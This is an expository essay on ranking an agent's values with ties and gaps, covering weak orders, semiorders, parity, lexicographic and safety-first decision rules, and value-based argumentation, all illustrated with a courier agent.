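# Ranking an Agent's Values with Ties, and Revising the Ranking as Evidence Comes In

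## Ranks, ties and gaps in an ordering of values

A value ordering ranks the things an agent cares about by how much they matter. Decision theorists, economists and logicians use such rankings because an agent usually cares about several things that conflict, and a person can often say which of two things matters more without knowing how much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* traces the study of how preferences fit together to Book III of Aristotle's *Topics*. In economics, Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that social scientists should make do with comparisons of more and less because nobody could measure pleasure accurately. Rankings then replaced quantities of pleasure as the basis of economic theory.

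A courier agent that carries parcels across a city will do as an example. It cares about safety (nobody hurt, nothing broken), punctuality, economy (fuel, tolls, wear on the vehicle) and quiet (engine noise under people's windows). Safety comes first. Punctuality and economy come next, level with each other, and quiet comes last:

safety ≻ punctuality ∼ economy ≻ quiet

Here ≻ means "ranks above" and ∼ means "ties with". After starting work, the courier finds evidence that quiet matters more than its designers assumed. Its ability to use that evidence depends partly on the form of its ordering. If the form forbids ties, for example, the courier cannot record that quiet matters exactly as much as economy, and one has to be ranked above the other without a reason.

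The courier chooses among routes, speeds and departure times, not between safety and quiet as such. A ranking of these options is an option ordering, which depends on the value ordering and on how well each option serves each value. Ranking values and ranking options are separate problems, and one can fail where the other succeeds. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, writes that incommensurable items "lack a common measure". Abstract values can lack one even when particular things that bear them are easy to compare. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a post about training language models on human feedback, quotes an example of Chang's. A state policy of proportional punishment does more for the state's political legitimacy than a meter maid's merciful decision not to write a ticket, even if justice and mercy have no common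 measure. Similarly, even if nobody had ranked punctuality against economy, a route both faster and cheaper than another would be better for the courier, provided the two match on safety and quiet.

An ordering also doesn't show how far apart the values are. Oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal for breakfast even though nobody can say by how much (example from Andersson and Hsieh 2025, *Incommensurable Values*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Scoring the courier's four values 4, 3, 3, 1 produces the same ordering as scoring them 900, 2, 2, 1. So, given only the ordering, it is meaningless to say that economy matters three times as much as quiet, and a tie between punctuality and economy doesn't set a rate for trading minutes against euros.

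### Strict orders, weak orders and partial preorders

All three forms come out of a single relation, ≽, read "matters at least as much as". For any two values x and y there are four possibilities:

- x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, so x ranks above y (x ≻ y);
- y ≽ x holds and x ≽ y does not, so y ranks above x;
- both hold, so x and y tie (x ∼ y);
- neither holds, so there is a gap between them.

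The relation is reflexive if every value matters at least as much as itself. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. For example, if safety matters at least as much as economy, and economy matters at least as much as quiet, then safety matters at least as much as quiet. The relation is complete if x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both) for every pair of values, which means there are no gaps.

| Form | Conditions on ≽ | The courier's values in that form |
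|---|---|---|
| Strict order | reflexive, transitive, complete, no two different values tie | safety ≻ punctuality ≻ economy ≻ quiet |
| Weak order | reflexive, transitive, complete | safety ≻ punctuality ∼ economy ≻ quiet |
| Partial preorder | reflexive, transitive | safety above punctuality and economy, both of these above quiet, no ranking between punctuality and economy |

The names for these orderings vary. Many mathematicians call a weak order a total preorder, and some authors use "partial order" for a relation with gaps but no ties.

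In a weak order, ties are also transitive, so the values fall into levels: {safety}, then {punctuality, economy}, then {quiet}. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) restates a theorem of Cantor's that, on a countable set, ≽ is a weak order exactly when some function u assigns each item a real number such that x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y). An ordering with a gap has no such function, because for any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other.

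### Telling a tie from a gap

In a single choice, a tie and a gap look alike because the agent will take either option. If one option then gets slightly better, the agent will prefer it if the two were tied, but may still have no preference if the ranking had a gap there.

Suppose the courier finds the motorway (20 minutes, a €3 toll) neither better nor worse than the back road (30 minutes, no toll), and the toll then drops by ten cents. Call the old motorway trip m, the cheaper one m⁺ and the back road b. If m and b were tied, m⁺ must be better than b. Since m⁺ ≽ m and m ≽ b, transitivity gives m⁺ ≽ b. If b ≽ m⁺ also held, then m ≽ b ≽ m⁺ would make the old toll at least as good as the new one, which is false. If there was a gap between m and b instead, m⁺ may be better than b, or the two may remain unranked.

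So if improving one option doesn't make it better than the other, the two weren't tied. If it does, that shows little, because a large enough discount on the other route would make it better than the back road whether the two were tied or in a gap. The test applies to options, since a value like punctuality can't itself be made slightly better. A gap between the courier's two routes therefore doesn't show a gap between punctuality and economy. The two values may tie in importance even if the agent has no settled rate for trading one against the other.

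Philosophers have used this reasoning to argue that some gaps are permanent features of value. Joseph Raz compared two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the Small-Improvement Argument and applies it to careers in corporate law and philosophy. Again, neither seems better, and adding $1,000 to the legal career doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one.

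The natural reply is ignorance. Careers are complicated, so perhaps one of them is better, or they are exactly equal, and all anyone can honestly report is uncertainty. Chang takes this seriously and answers with a case where ignorance is hard to believe in. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. On the question of what tastes better to you, you are the authority, so it is odd to insist that a hidden fact escapes you. (Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee fades while one drinks the tea, having had the trouble with whiskeys. Chang offers two dresses in plain view instead.)

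Most comparisons of interest are not matters of taste, though. For these, Chang imagines a philosophy appointments committee that has read everything two candidates wrote, sought opinions from around the world, argued at length, and concluded that neither shows more talent than the other. Chang argues that the members have positive evidence that neither is better, and don't just lack evidence that one is. This example is weaker than the tea case because a thorough committee can still be wrong, and Chang claims only that its judgement has some warrant.

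Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a judgment about any particular pair. Suppose X and Y are two very different careers, and that X would be better than Y with enough money added and worse with enough taken away. Suppose also that a single dollar can never change a career from worse than Y to better than Y. Then some version of X, called X*, is neither better nor worse than Y. X* can't be equal to Y either, because then X* plus fifty cents would be better than Y and X* minus fifty cents would be worse, which contradicts the assumption about a single dollar.

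This resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which no single grain ever turns a non-heap into a heap, and it suggests the other main reply, that "better than" may be vague in the way "bald" is vague. On that view one of the usual relations holds between the careers, but it is indeterminate which. Espinoza (2008), in *The Small Improvement Argument*, contends that the argument cannot distinguish true incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. John Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for gaps at all. Broome's argument rests on what Broome calls the collapsing principle, and Andersson and Hsieh report that critics have brought many counterexamples against it. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on Broome's argument and builds a formal model in which vagueness and gaps coexist. Broome's strong claim therefore looks shaky, but Espinoza's more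 modest one does more damage to the small improvement test, because it leaves the test able to rule out a tie but not to identify what holds instead.

Isaac Levi's *Hard Choices* (1986) traces the difficulty to conflict among the considerations relevant to a choice. As Chang reads Levi, these considerations remain in conflict, and "better", "worse" and "equally good" are all still admissible. A courier following this approach would keep several rankings of punctuality and economy and treat as settled only the comparisons that all of them share.

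Chang concludes that some items are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Chang calls this fourth relation parity. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor, with each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi because he is plainly more creative. If a small change in a single respect can never make comparable items incomparable, then Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument also relies on vagueness, here in the phrase "is comparable with".

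Whoever is right, ≽ cannot distinguish a pair on a par from a pair with no relation, because in both cases ≽ holds in neither direction. Chang therefore objects that partial orderings underdescribe the attitudes an agent can have. Joshua Gert instead represented an item's value by a range of numbers, say 3 to 5 for the deliciousness of a meal, and counted one item as better than another only if its lowest number exceeds the other's highest. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, rejects this model because it breaks basic axioms of comparison. One fault is that a meal that improves from [3, 5] to [3.1, 5.1] does not count as better than it was.

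For someone maintaining the courier's ordering, the cause of a gap matters more than its metaphysics. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences distinguishes gaps with exactly one right resolution, which the agent hasn't yet found, from gaps that could be resolved in several ways and gaps that can't be resolved. If the courier hasn't ranked quiet against economy because nobody asked the residents, a survey should close the gap. If the residents have thought hard and still can't say, a larger survey would waste money. The gap looks the same in the ordering either way, so it helps to record the reason with it.

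### Differences too small to notice

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the assumption that ties are transitive, arguing that people cannot discriminate utility perfectly. In Luce's example, as Suzuki quotes it, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Between these are enough cups to make 401 in all, each a hundredth of a cube sweeter than the one before. The drinker is indifferent between every cup and its neighbour but still prefers the first cup to the last. If ties were transitive, these 400 ties would make the first and last cups equal.

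A semiorder is a ranking with a threshold. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, on a finite set, ≻ is a semiorder exactly when there are a function u and a positive number δ such that x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ. A semiorder can also be defined without numbers, by three conditions: no item ranks above itself; if w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x; and if w ≻ x ≻ y, then any item z satisfies w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

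Suppose the courier's designers score importance from 0 to 1 and ignore differences of up to 0.05. Punctuality gets 0.58, economy 0.54 and quiet 0.50. Punctuality now "ties" with economy and economy with quiet, but punctuality ranks above quiet, and no division into levels fits. (The threshold might also stand for sampling error in the scores, in which case it shrinks as data come in.)

Thresholds within single respects can even produce a cycle in overall preference. In an example by George Schumm, retold in the encyclopedia entry, an agent chooses among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The red ball in box 1 is noticeably nicer than the one in box 2, the green ball in box 2 is noticeably nicer than the one in box 3, and the blue ball in box 3 is noticeably nicer than the one in box 1. In each comparison, the agent notices no difference between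 the boxes in the other two colors. The agent therefore prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1.

In the small-improvement test, a threshold can also look like a gap. Suppose the courier cares about arrival times but ignores differences of five minutes or less. Deliveries at 10:08 and 10:04 then seem equal. Moving the later one to 10:02 makes it six minutes earlier, a noticeable improvement, but it still seems equal to the delivery at 10:04. This result was supposed to rule out a tie and show a gap, yet every option here has an exact place on one scale. A larger improvement avoids the mistake. If the threshold is δ and x and y are within δ of each other, improving x by more than 2δ puts it above y. Gaps between very different options often remain after much larger improvements, though there is no general bound on how large.

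### What each form costs

Each permission, first for ties and then for gaps, multiplies the number of orderings that an agent might have.

| Number of values | Strict orders | Weak orders | Semiorders | Partial preorders (including weak orders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 19 | 29 |
| 4 | 24 | 75 | 183 | 355 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 | 2,371 | 6,942 |

Of the thirteen weak orders on three values, six are strict, six have two values tied above or below the third, and one has all three tied. The other sixteen preorders each have at least one gap, ranging from a single missing comparison to no ranking at all.

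The number of possible orderings limits how quickly an interviewer can find the correct one. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining candidates, so with five values the interviewer needs at least 7 answers in the worst case to identify a strict order, 10 for a weak order and 13 for a partial preorder. Real interviews take longer, since few questions split the candidates evenly and people answer inconsistently.

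The strict order is the easiest to learn and the most likely to be false. If the designers believe punctuality and economy matter equally, but a strict order forces them to write punctuality ≻ economy, the invented comparison affects decisions just as a real one would. If the agent applies its values strictly in order of rank, a gain of one second would outweigh a saving of any size.

Gaps cause different problems. An agent with gaps may face several options that nothing beats, with no guidance for choosing among them, and a series of individually permissible swaps can leave it worse off than when it started. Gaps also undermine otherwise safe shortcuts in reasoning. In a weak order, "not worse" and "at least as good" mean the same thing, but with gaps, one option can be not worse than another without being at least as good. This matters for the Pareto principle, on which an outcome is better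 overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Many famous authors write "not worse" in place of "at least as good", and Hedden points out that the resulting stronger principle yields cycles.

It takes only two customers to build one. Let deliveries come in two kinds, a and b, each with an improved version (a⁺ ≻ a and b⁺ ≻ b), and let there be no ranking between the kinds. Write the first customer's delivery first. The "not worse" principle then gives

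(a⁺, b) ≻ (a, a⁺) ≻ (b⁺, a) ≻ (b, b⁺) ≻ (a⁺, b).

In each comparison, the left pair is better than the right pair for one customer, and the two pairs are unranked for the other. A program that counts one option as "at least as good" as another whenever it is not worse will produce the same cycle.

### Filling the gaps

A designer can always remove the gaps from an ordering. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order can be extended to a total order, which keeps all the existing comparisons and ranks every pair. To fill a gap, the designer takes two items x and y that are not ranked against each other and puts x above y. To keep the ordering transitive, the designer also puts everything at or above x above everything at or below y. This could create a cycle only if y were already at or above x, which is impossible because the two were unranked. With a finite list of values, the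 designer can repeat this step until no gaps remain. If the ordering also contains ties, the designer can preserve them by treating each group of tied values as one item while filling the gaps.

Gaps can therefore always be filled without contradicting what the agent already holds, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer one way of filling them. Suppose the courier acquires a fifth value, the privacy of its customers, and we know only that privacy ranks above quiet. Privacy could rank above safety, level with it, between safety and the middle pair, level with that pair, or between that pair and quiet. Five weak orders therefore extend the current ordering. Safety ranks above quiet in all five, so that conclusion follows from the courier's values. Any conclusion that holds in only some of them also depends on a choice made by whoever filled the gap.

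Filling one gap can also fill others. If the designer ranks privacy above safety, transitivity places it above punctuality and economy too. Turning every gap into a tie is also a mistake. In the toll example, the back road was unranked against the motorway both before and after the discount. If both gaps became ties, the motorway would be equally good at the old toll and the new one, despite the discount.

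Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, faced these choices while trying to assemble a model of human preferences from the fragments that people have in mind. *Partial preferences and models*, from March 2019, describes a fragment as a comparison between two settings of a few foreground variables, such as running home and walking home. One setting makes a better world than the other for any normal values of the background variables, such as the GDP of Sweden. Because a fragment compares only two settings, it cannot express "the more people smile, the better", which ranks three smiling people above two and two above one.

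In July 2019 Armstrong moved to preorders, which solved the problem. One world ranks at or above another if it has at least as many smiling people and is otherwise the same. Worlds that differ in other ways are not ranked against each other. Turning the preorder into numbers was harder. In the simple case the worlds form separate chains, and Armstrong spaced the utilities in each chain evenly around zero, so that a chain of three worlds gets −2, 0 and 2. Messier preorders required an optimisation. Centring each chain on zero fills a gap in the ranking by convention. It gives a chain of comfortable worlds and a chain of wretched ones the same average utility, though nobody compared them.

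By September, Armstrong had also given up preorders. Armstrong (2019) says in *Toy model piece #4* that they allow far too many kinds of structure, and replaces them with a one-to-one map from each world to a counterpart in which one key feature differs. Such a map can produce only chains and cycles, which are easy to turn into utilities. But it cannot send apples to two places, so a reader asked how to express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches. Armstrong's answer was to split it into two preferences.

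### Choosing a form

The choice of ordering depends first on what the available evidence can distinguish. If the people who supply the comparisons can answer "equal" and "can't say" separately, a partial preorder preserves that difference and a weak order loses it. If the questionnaire offers only "no preference", recording a tie is a guess, and it is worth the extra time to ask some small-improvement questions about concrete options. If the ranking comes from numerical scores with a margin around them, a semiorder describes it accurately. The designer can still cut the scores into levels for convenience, but the cuts will separate some values that lie within the margin of each other.

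What the agent can do when it reaches a gap in its ordering also matters. An agent that can stop and ask a dispatcher can use gaps to decide when to ask. One that must take the left or right fork in the next two seconds needs a fallback rule for every gap, and that rule then acts as a ranking, though no one has examined it as one. The number of values matters too. Going from three values to five raises the number of possible preorders from 29 to 6,942, and few sources of evidence grow that fast.

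A weak order is the sensible choice for the courier because it has only four values, its designers have compared punctuality and economy and judged them equal, and it makes most of its decisions in traffic. A new value, such as privacy, should still enter the ranking with gaps around it until somebody has compared it with the others.

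## Getting from ranked values to a choice of action

The ordering safety ≻ punctuality ∼ economy ≻ quiet doesn't by itself determine which route the courier should take. Suppose a parcel can go by three routes, and the designers have scored each route from 0 to 10 on how well it serves each value.

| Route | Safety | Punctuality | Economy | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
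| C | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

No route matches or beats another on all four values, so the designers have to add a rule for combining the scores. Here are four rules that respect the ordering in some sense, with their results.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic, adding scores inside the tied level | A, then B, then C |
| Lexicographic, requiring dominance inside the tied level | A and B undecided, C last |
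| Weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1 | C, then B, then A |
| Safety tolerance of one point, then adding scores | C wins |

### How the four rules work

A lexicographic rule compares options on the top level first and uses a lower level only when the higher ones don't decide, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match. The standard version doesn't allow ties between values. In *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025), for example, no two objectives are equally important. The courier has two values on one level, so it needs an extra rule for that level.

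The simplest way to handle tied values is to add their scores. A and B both get 8 for safety and C gets 7, so C comes last regardless of its other scores. Punctuality and economy are tied, and their combined score is 12 for A and 11 for B. A therefore wins, and the courier never considers quiet, where B leads by seven points.

A's one-point lead depends on how the scores are scaled. If the designers had multiplied the economy scores by 1.5, A would get 13.5 and B would get 14. The result flips once an economy point is worth more than 4/3 of a punctuality point. Adding scores within a level therefore requires an exchange rate that the ordering doesn't contain.

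Dominance avoids the exchange rate. On this rule, one route beats another within a level only if it is at least as good on every value in the level and better on at least one. A is more punctual and B is cheaper, so the middle level leaves them undecided. The designers could stop there and let the courier take either. They could also move on to quiet, where B wins, but then the rule can go round in a circle. Add a route D with scores (8, 8, 2, 10):

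- A beats D, because it is better on both punctuality and economy;
- D beats B, because the middle level is undecided and D is quieter;
- B beats A, because the middle level is undecided and B is quieter.

The cycle comes from treating a gap as though it were a tie. Adding scores can't produce one, because any two sums are comparable.

The third rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With weights 4, 2, 2 and 1, A gets 32 + 18 + 6 + 2 = 58, B gets 63 and C gets 73, the reverse of the first rule's ranking. These weights fit the value ordering, but so do many others. If the lower weights stay at 2, 2 and 1, C stays ahead of A until the weight on safety passes 19, and the ordering gives no reason to choose 4 over 20. The designers would have to base the weights on something else, such as the courier's past choices.

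Large enough weights can reproduce the lexicographic rule when scores are whole numbers. With weights of 231, 11, 11 and 1, one point of safety outweighs the 230 points that the other values could contribute together, and the ranking is again A, B, C. If scores can vary continuously, neither weights nor any other way of giving each option a single number can reproduce the rule. Even with just safety and quiet, each level of safety would need its own interval of numbers, running from the loudest route at that level to the quietest, and no two intervals could overlap. This is impossible because each interval would contain a different fraction, and there are more levels of safety than fractions.

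The fourth rule treats safety scores within one point of the best as equal. All three routes fall within that margin, so C wins on the middle level, with 18 points against 12 and 11 for the other two.

### What a strict ranking forbids

Under the lexicographic rule, no gain on a lower value makes up for any loss on a higher one. C scores one point lower than A on safety, six points higher on economy and seven points higher on quiet, and it would still lose to A if it scored a thousand points higher on each of the last two. The same applies to risks, so a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of an accident outweighs any gain in punctuality.

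This conflicts with an axiom of the standard theory of choice under risk. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions for an agent's preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, to match a ranking by expected utility. The preferences have to be complete and transitive. They also have to satisfy independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the preference between them unchanged. The fourth condition is continuity:

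if p ≽ q ≽ r, then αp + (1 − α)r ∼ q for some probability α between 0 and 1.

Let p be an on-time delivery, q a late one, and r an accident that injures a cyclist. Continuity requires some probability α at which a gamble with chance α of p and chance 1 − α of r is exactly as good as q for certain. If safety strictly outranks punctuality, there is no such α. The gamble is worse than q at any α below 1, because it carries some risk of the accident, and better than q at α = 1, because the delivery is then certain to be on time. People who drive to work to save ten minutes accept gambles like this every morning, which is some reason to think that few of them rank safety strictly first.

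In 1954, Melvin Hausner worked out what preferences look like without the continuity axiom. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) restate his result that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when some function gives each outcome a vector of utilities, and the agent compares lotteries lexicographically by their expected vectors. When continuity also holds, the vectors need only one dimension, which is the ordinary case. The vectors are unique up to a transformation u ↦ Au + b, where A is a lower triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal. If safety ranks above punctuality, adding a multiple of the safety utility to the punctuality utility changes no preference, because punctuality only matters when expected safety is equal, but adding punctuality to safety would change preferences.

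So an agent that ranks its values strictly can still be an expected-utility maximiser of a kind, and the lexicographic rule is more than a crude shortcut. The theorem doesn't specify how many dimensions the vectors need or what each dimension represents. Shakerinava and colleagues answer both questions for a case close to the courier's. They suppose that one outcome, o†, is critically unsafe, and add an axiom they call Safety First: for any lotteries p and q over safe outcomes and any ε > 0, the mixture εo† + (1 − ε)p is worse than q. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, and the agent isn't indifferent between all of them, two dimensions are enough. The agent compares lotteries by the probability of avoiding o† and, if those probabilities are equal, by expected utility given that o† is avoided.

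The courier makes many choices in a row, which decision theorists model as a Markov decision process: in each state the agent takes an action, and the state and action fix the probabilities of what happens next. To extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of events, Shakerinava and colleagues add a memorylessness axiom. For any event e, either putting e in front of two possible futures leaves the preference between them unchanged, or e is terminal and makes all futures equally good. The four axioms hold exactly when the utility of e followed by a future τ has the form

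u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

with u = 0 for the empty sequence. Here r(e) is a vector of rewards, and Γ(e) is a matrix of the same triangular kind as A above, or zero if e is terminal. A different axiom about swapping futures, which the paper uses in place of memorylessness, reduces Γ(e) to a single discount factor γ.

In an illustration from the paper, an agent has four steps, and leaving certain colored states carries a 0.1 probability of disaster. From the green state, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because going left is safer. From the red state, the two directions are equally safe, so it goes right and collects the reward. The agent must track two numbers in each state, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward.

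As with ordinary processes, if one of these processes is finite and every diagonal entry of Γ is below 1, some fixed policy, with one action for each state and no randomising, is optimal from every starting state. The Safety First case doesn't meet this condition, because its first diagonal entry is exactly 1 (the agent doesn't discount a later disaster). For a delivery with a limited number of steps, working backwards from the last step still gives an optimal plan. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) covers a wider range of payoffs. If expected payoffs are finite under every strategy, then for any given strategy, some strategy without randomising is lexicographically at least as good. This can fail when an expected payoff may be infinite.

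A limit on expected risk works differently. Suppose the courier must keep its accident risk at or below 1% and otherwise go as fast as possible. The motorway has a 2% risk and the back road has none. The best policy is to choose between them by tossing a coin, which meets the limit exactly and is faster on average than always taking the back road. A courier that ranks safety strictly first takes the back road every time. Tossing a coin seems a strange way to be careful, and it violates independence as well as continuity.

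### When lower values almost never count

The standard objection to lexicographic rules is that options rarely tie exactly on the top-ranked value. The courier's designers scored safety in whole points, so routes A and B tied at 8. If they had estimated accident probabilities to six decimal places, one route would nearly always be slightly safer than the rest, and the courier's other three values would rarely affect its choice. The courier might not deliver anything, because leaving the parcel in the depot is safer than any route. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives suit only settings where the objectives can't be traded off, and that such settings may be uncommon in practice.

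One reply is tolerance, which Wray and Zilberstein, in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, describe as accepting slightly less than the optimum on a higher priority so that a lower one can improve. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, added it, under the name slack, to a planner for a semi-autonomous car whose driver wants both a short trip and little manual driving. In each state, the algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) computes the expected cost of every action on the first objective, keeps the actions within ε of the lowest cost, compares the remaining actions on the second objective, and so on down the list. Since the tolerance applies at every step, small losses can add up. With a tolerance of 0.1 points at each of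 twenty turnings, the courier could end up two points below the safest trip.

Tolerance also makes the choice depend on which other routes are available. Among A, B and C, a tolerance of one point gives C. Adding a route E with scores (9, 1, 1, 1) raises the best safety score to 9, so C, at 7, drops out and A wins on the middle level. The courier switches from C to A because of a route it doesn't take. Applying the tolerance to pairs of routes instead would remove this dependence but allow cycles. If three routes have safety scores of 8, 7 and 6, the second could beat the first on economy and the third could beat the second on economy, while the first beats the third on safety.

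Someone also has to choose the size of the tolerance. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), which is about finding changes to a case that would change a classifier's output, lists this as the main disadvantage of the lexicographic approach. It defends the approach by arguing that people find it much easier to put objectives in order than to give them exact weights. But only two of the paper's four objectives had a fairly natural order, so the experiments used two different orderings.

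A second reply is to set a threshold above which extra safety stops counting. Suppose the courier treats every safety score above 7 as 7. A, B and C then tie on safety, and C wins on the middle level. C still wins when E is added, because E's 9 also becomes a 7. The rule is still transitive, since it is the lexicographic rule applied to adjusted scores. If every route falls below 7, the courier takes the safest one, whereas a hard requirement of 7 would leave it with no permissible route. The drawback is that a route scoring 10 for safety loses to a slightly cheaper one scoring 7. Using the full safety score as a final tie-breaker, below quiet, would help only when everything else is equal. The choice of threshold also needs a justification, since moving it from 7 to 8 changes the winner from C to A.

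The third reply is to use different orderings in different places. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, give the example of a car that puts travel time first on a highway, pedestrian safety first in busy urban areas, and avoiding uneven surfaces first in a construction zone. Each state belongs to a context, and each context has its own strict ordering. The contexts are ranked too, so when a stretch of road is both urban and under construction, the higher-ranked context applies. The courier might use the ordering safety ≻ quiet ≻ punctuality ∼ economy on a residential street at night. B would then beat A, because they tie on safety and B is far quieter.

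The planner computes a policy for each context as though that context covered the whole map, then uses each policy only within its own context. At the border between two contexts, one policy may send the robot east and the other send it straight back. Rustagi and colleagues therefore check whether the robot has any chance of reaching its goal from each state. If it has none from some state, they recompute the policy of the lowest-ranked context involved while holding the higher-ranked ones fixed, and recompute higher-ranked policies only if the problem persists. In simulated warehouse deliveries, the combined policy reached the goal in 83% of trials without repair and in all of them with it. When the planner had to infer the contexts from ten expert trajectories, the repaired policy reached the goal in 96% of warehouse trials but only 63% of trials in a taxi simulation. The repair worked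 in the taxi simulation too, but the planner had assigned some states to the wrong contexts.

For the courier, the threshold seems the best of the three. It preserves transitivity, and a route that the courier doesn't take can't affect its choice. Contextual orderings are useful if the designers think that quiet matters more at night, but within each context the top value can still keep the others from affecting the choice.

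A designer could also give up strict priority without fixing any weights. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, sets out factors and priorities for Claude to weigh in "holistic judgments", along with some things it should never do. A lower priority can then affect the choice even when the options aren't exactly tied on the higher ones, but outsiders can't calculate the choice from the list of priorities alone.

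### Ranking the values behind arguments

So far every route has had a score for every value. Often the courier, or the people instructing it, will instead have arguments such as "take the motorway because the parcel is late" and "take the back road because it saves the toll". Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* uses a value ordering to settle conflicts between such arguments. The framework specifies a set of arguments, which ones attack which, and the value each one promotes. An attack succeeds unless the attacked argument's value ranks strictly above the attacker's. For example, someone who ranks equality above enterprise can accept that enterprise deserves a reward and still support a higher income tax.

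An agent can accept a set of arguments together if none of them defeats another and the set defeats every outside argument that defeats one of its members. Bench-Capon calls a largest such set a preferred extension. Take three arguments:

- m: use the motorway, because the parcel will arrive on time (punctuality);
- b: use the back road, because it saves the toll (economy);
- n: avoid the back road, because it would wake people up (quiet).

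m and b attack each other, and n attacks b. Since punctuality and economy tie, the attacks between m and b both succeed. The attack from n fails, because economy ranks above quiet. This gives two preferred extensions, {m, n} and {b, n}, and the courier can defend either road. If quiet rose just far enough to tie with economy, the attack from n would succeed, b would be out, and only {m, n} would remain. Quiet doesn't have to outrank economy to defeat an argument based on it.

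Under the lexicographic rule, a tie on one level moves the comparison to the next, but in this framework a tie between two values lets attacks succeed in both directions. The same happens when nobody has compared the values, because only a strict preference blocks an attack. The framework therefore treats punctuality and economy the same way whether they are ranked equal or have never been compared.

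Ties also weaken Bench-Capon's main results, which assume that one of any two values ranks higher. One result concerns three arguments that attack each other in a ring, two based on economy and one on punctuality. The punctuality argument is acceptable whichever value ranks higher. If punctuality ranks higher, the attack on its argument fails. If economy does, the first economy argument survives and defeats the second, which attacks the punctuality argument. But if the values tie, all three attacks succeed and the agent can't accept any of the arguments, including the punctuality argument it would accept under either strict ranking.

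Later work often leaves ties out. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) allows only strict rankings of values. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) allows partial rankings, but defines an argument as "objectively accepted" if it is acceptable under every strict, complete ranking. Its example is a debate about city development, with six arguments about sustainability, economics and traffic. Each argument is acceptable under at least one of the six strict rankings, and two, both about traffic, are acceptable under all six. Checking rankings one by one soon becomes impractical, since ten values have 3,628,800 strict rankings. There is probably no fast general method, because deciding whether an argument is acceptable under some ranking is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is acceptable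 under all of them is co-NP-complete.

### Preferences from bundles of properties

A ranking of single values can't express every way values combine. For example, quiet might matter a lot on a slow delivery and hardly at all on an emergency one. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, rank whole bundles of properties instead. In their model, an agent cares about some set M of properties at a given time. It prefers option x to option y exactly when its "weighing relation" ranks x's bundle of properties from M above y's.

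Dietrich and List give the example of choosing between cakes that may be sweet (S), healthy (H), both or neither. Suppose the weighing relation is {S, H} > {H} > {S} > ∅. If the agent cares about both properties, it prefers a cake that is only healthy to one that is only sweet. If it cares only about sweetness, it prefers the sweet one, even with the same weighing relation. Let M be the set of properties the agent cares about. Dietrich and List prove that, provided the overlap of any two possible sets M is also possible, preferences can be derived from a single weighing relation in this way if and only if they satisfy two axioms. The first is that the agent is indifferent between options that have the same properties in M. The second is that adding a property to M doesn't change the preference between two options that both lack it. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), they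 let M vary with the context of the choice.

The lexicographic rule is a special case of a general weighing relation. If we treat the courier's values as yes-or-no properties (safe, punctual, economical, quiet), there are 16 possible bundles. The lexicographic rule counts how many properties a bundle has within the tied level, punctuality and economy. It sorts the bundles into 12 levels, and two bundles tie only when their sole difference is that one has punctuality and the other has economy. A general weighing relation could put the 16 bundles in any order, but the courier's designers would have far more to specify. For four values that mostly act separately, the extra freedom is probably not worth that work.

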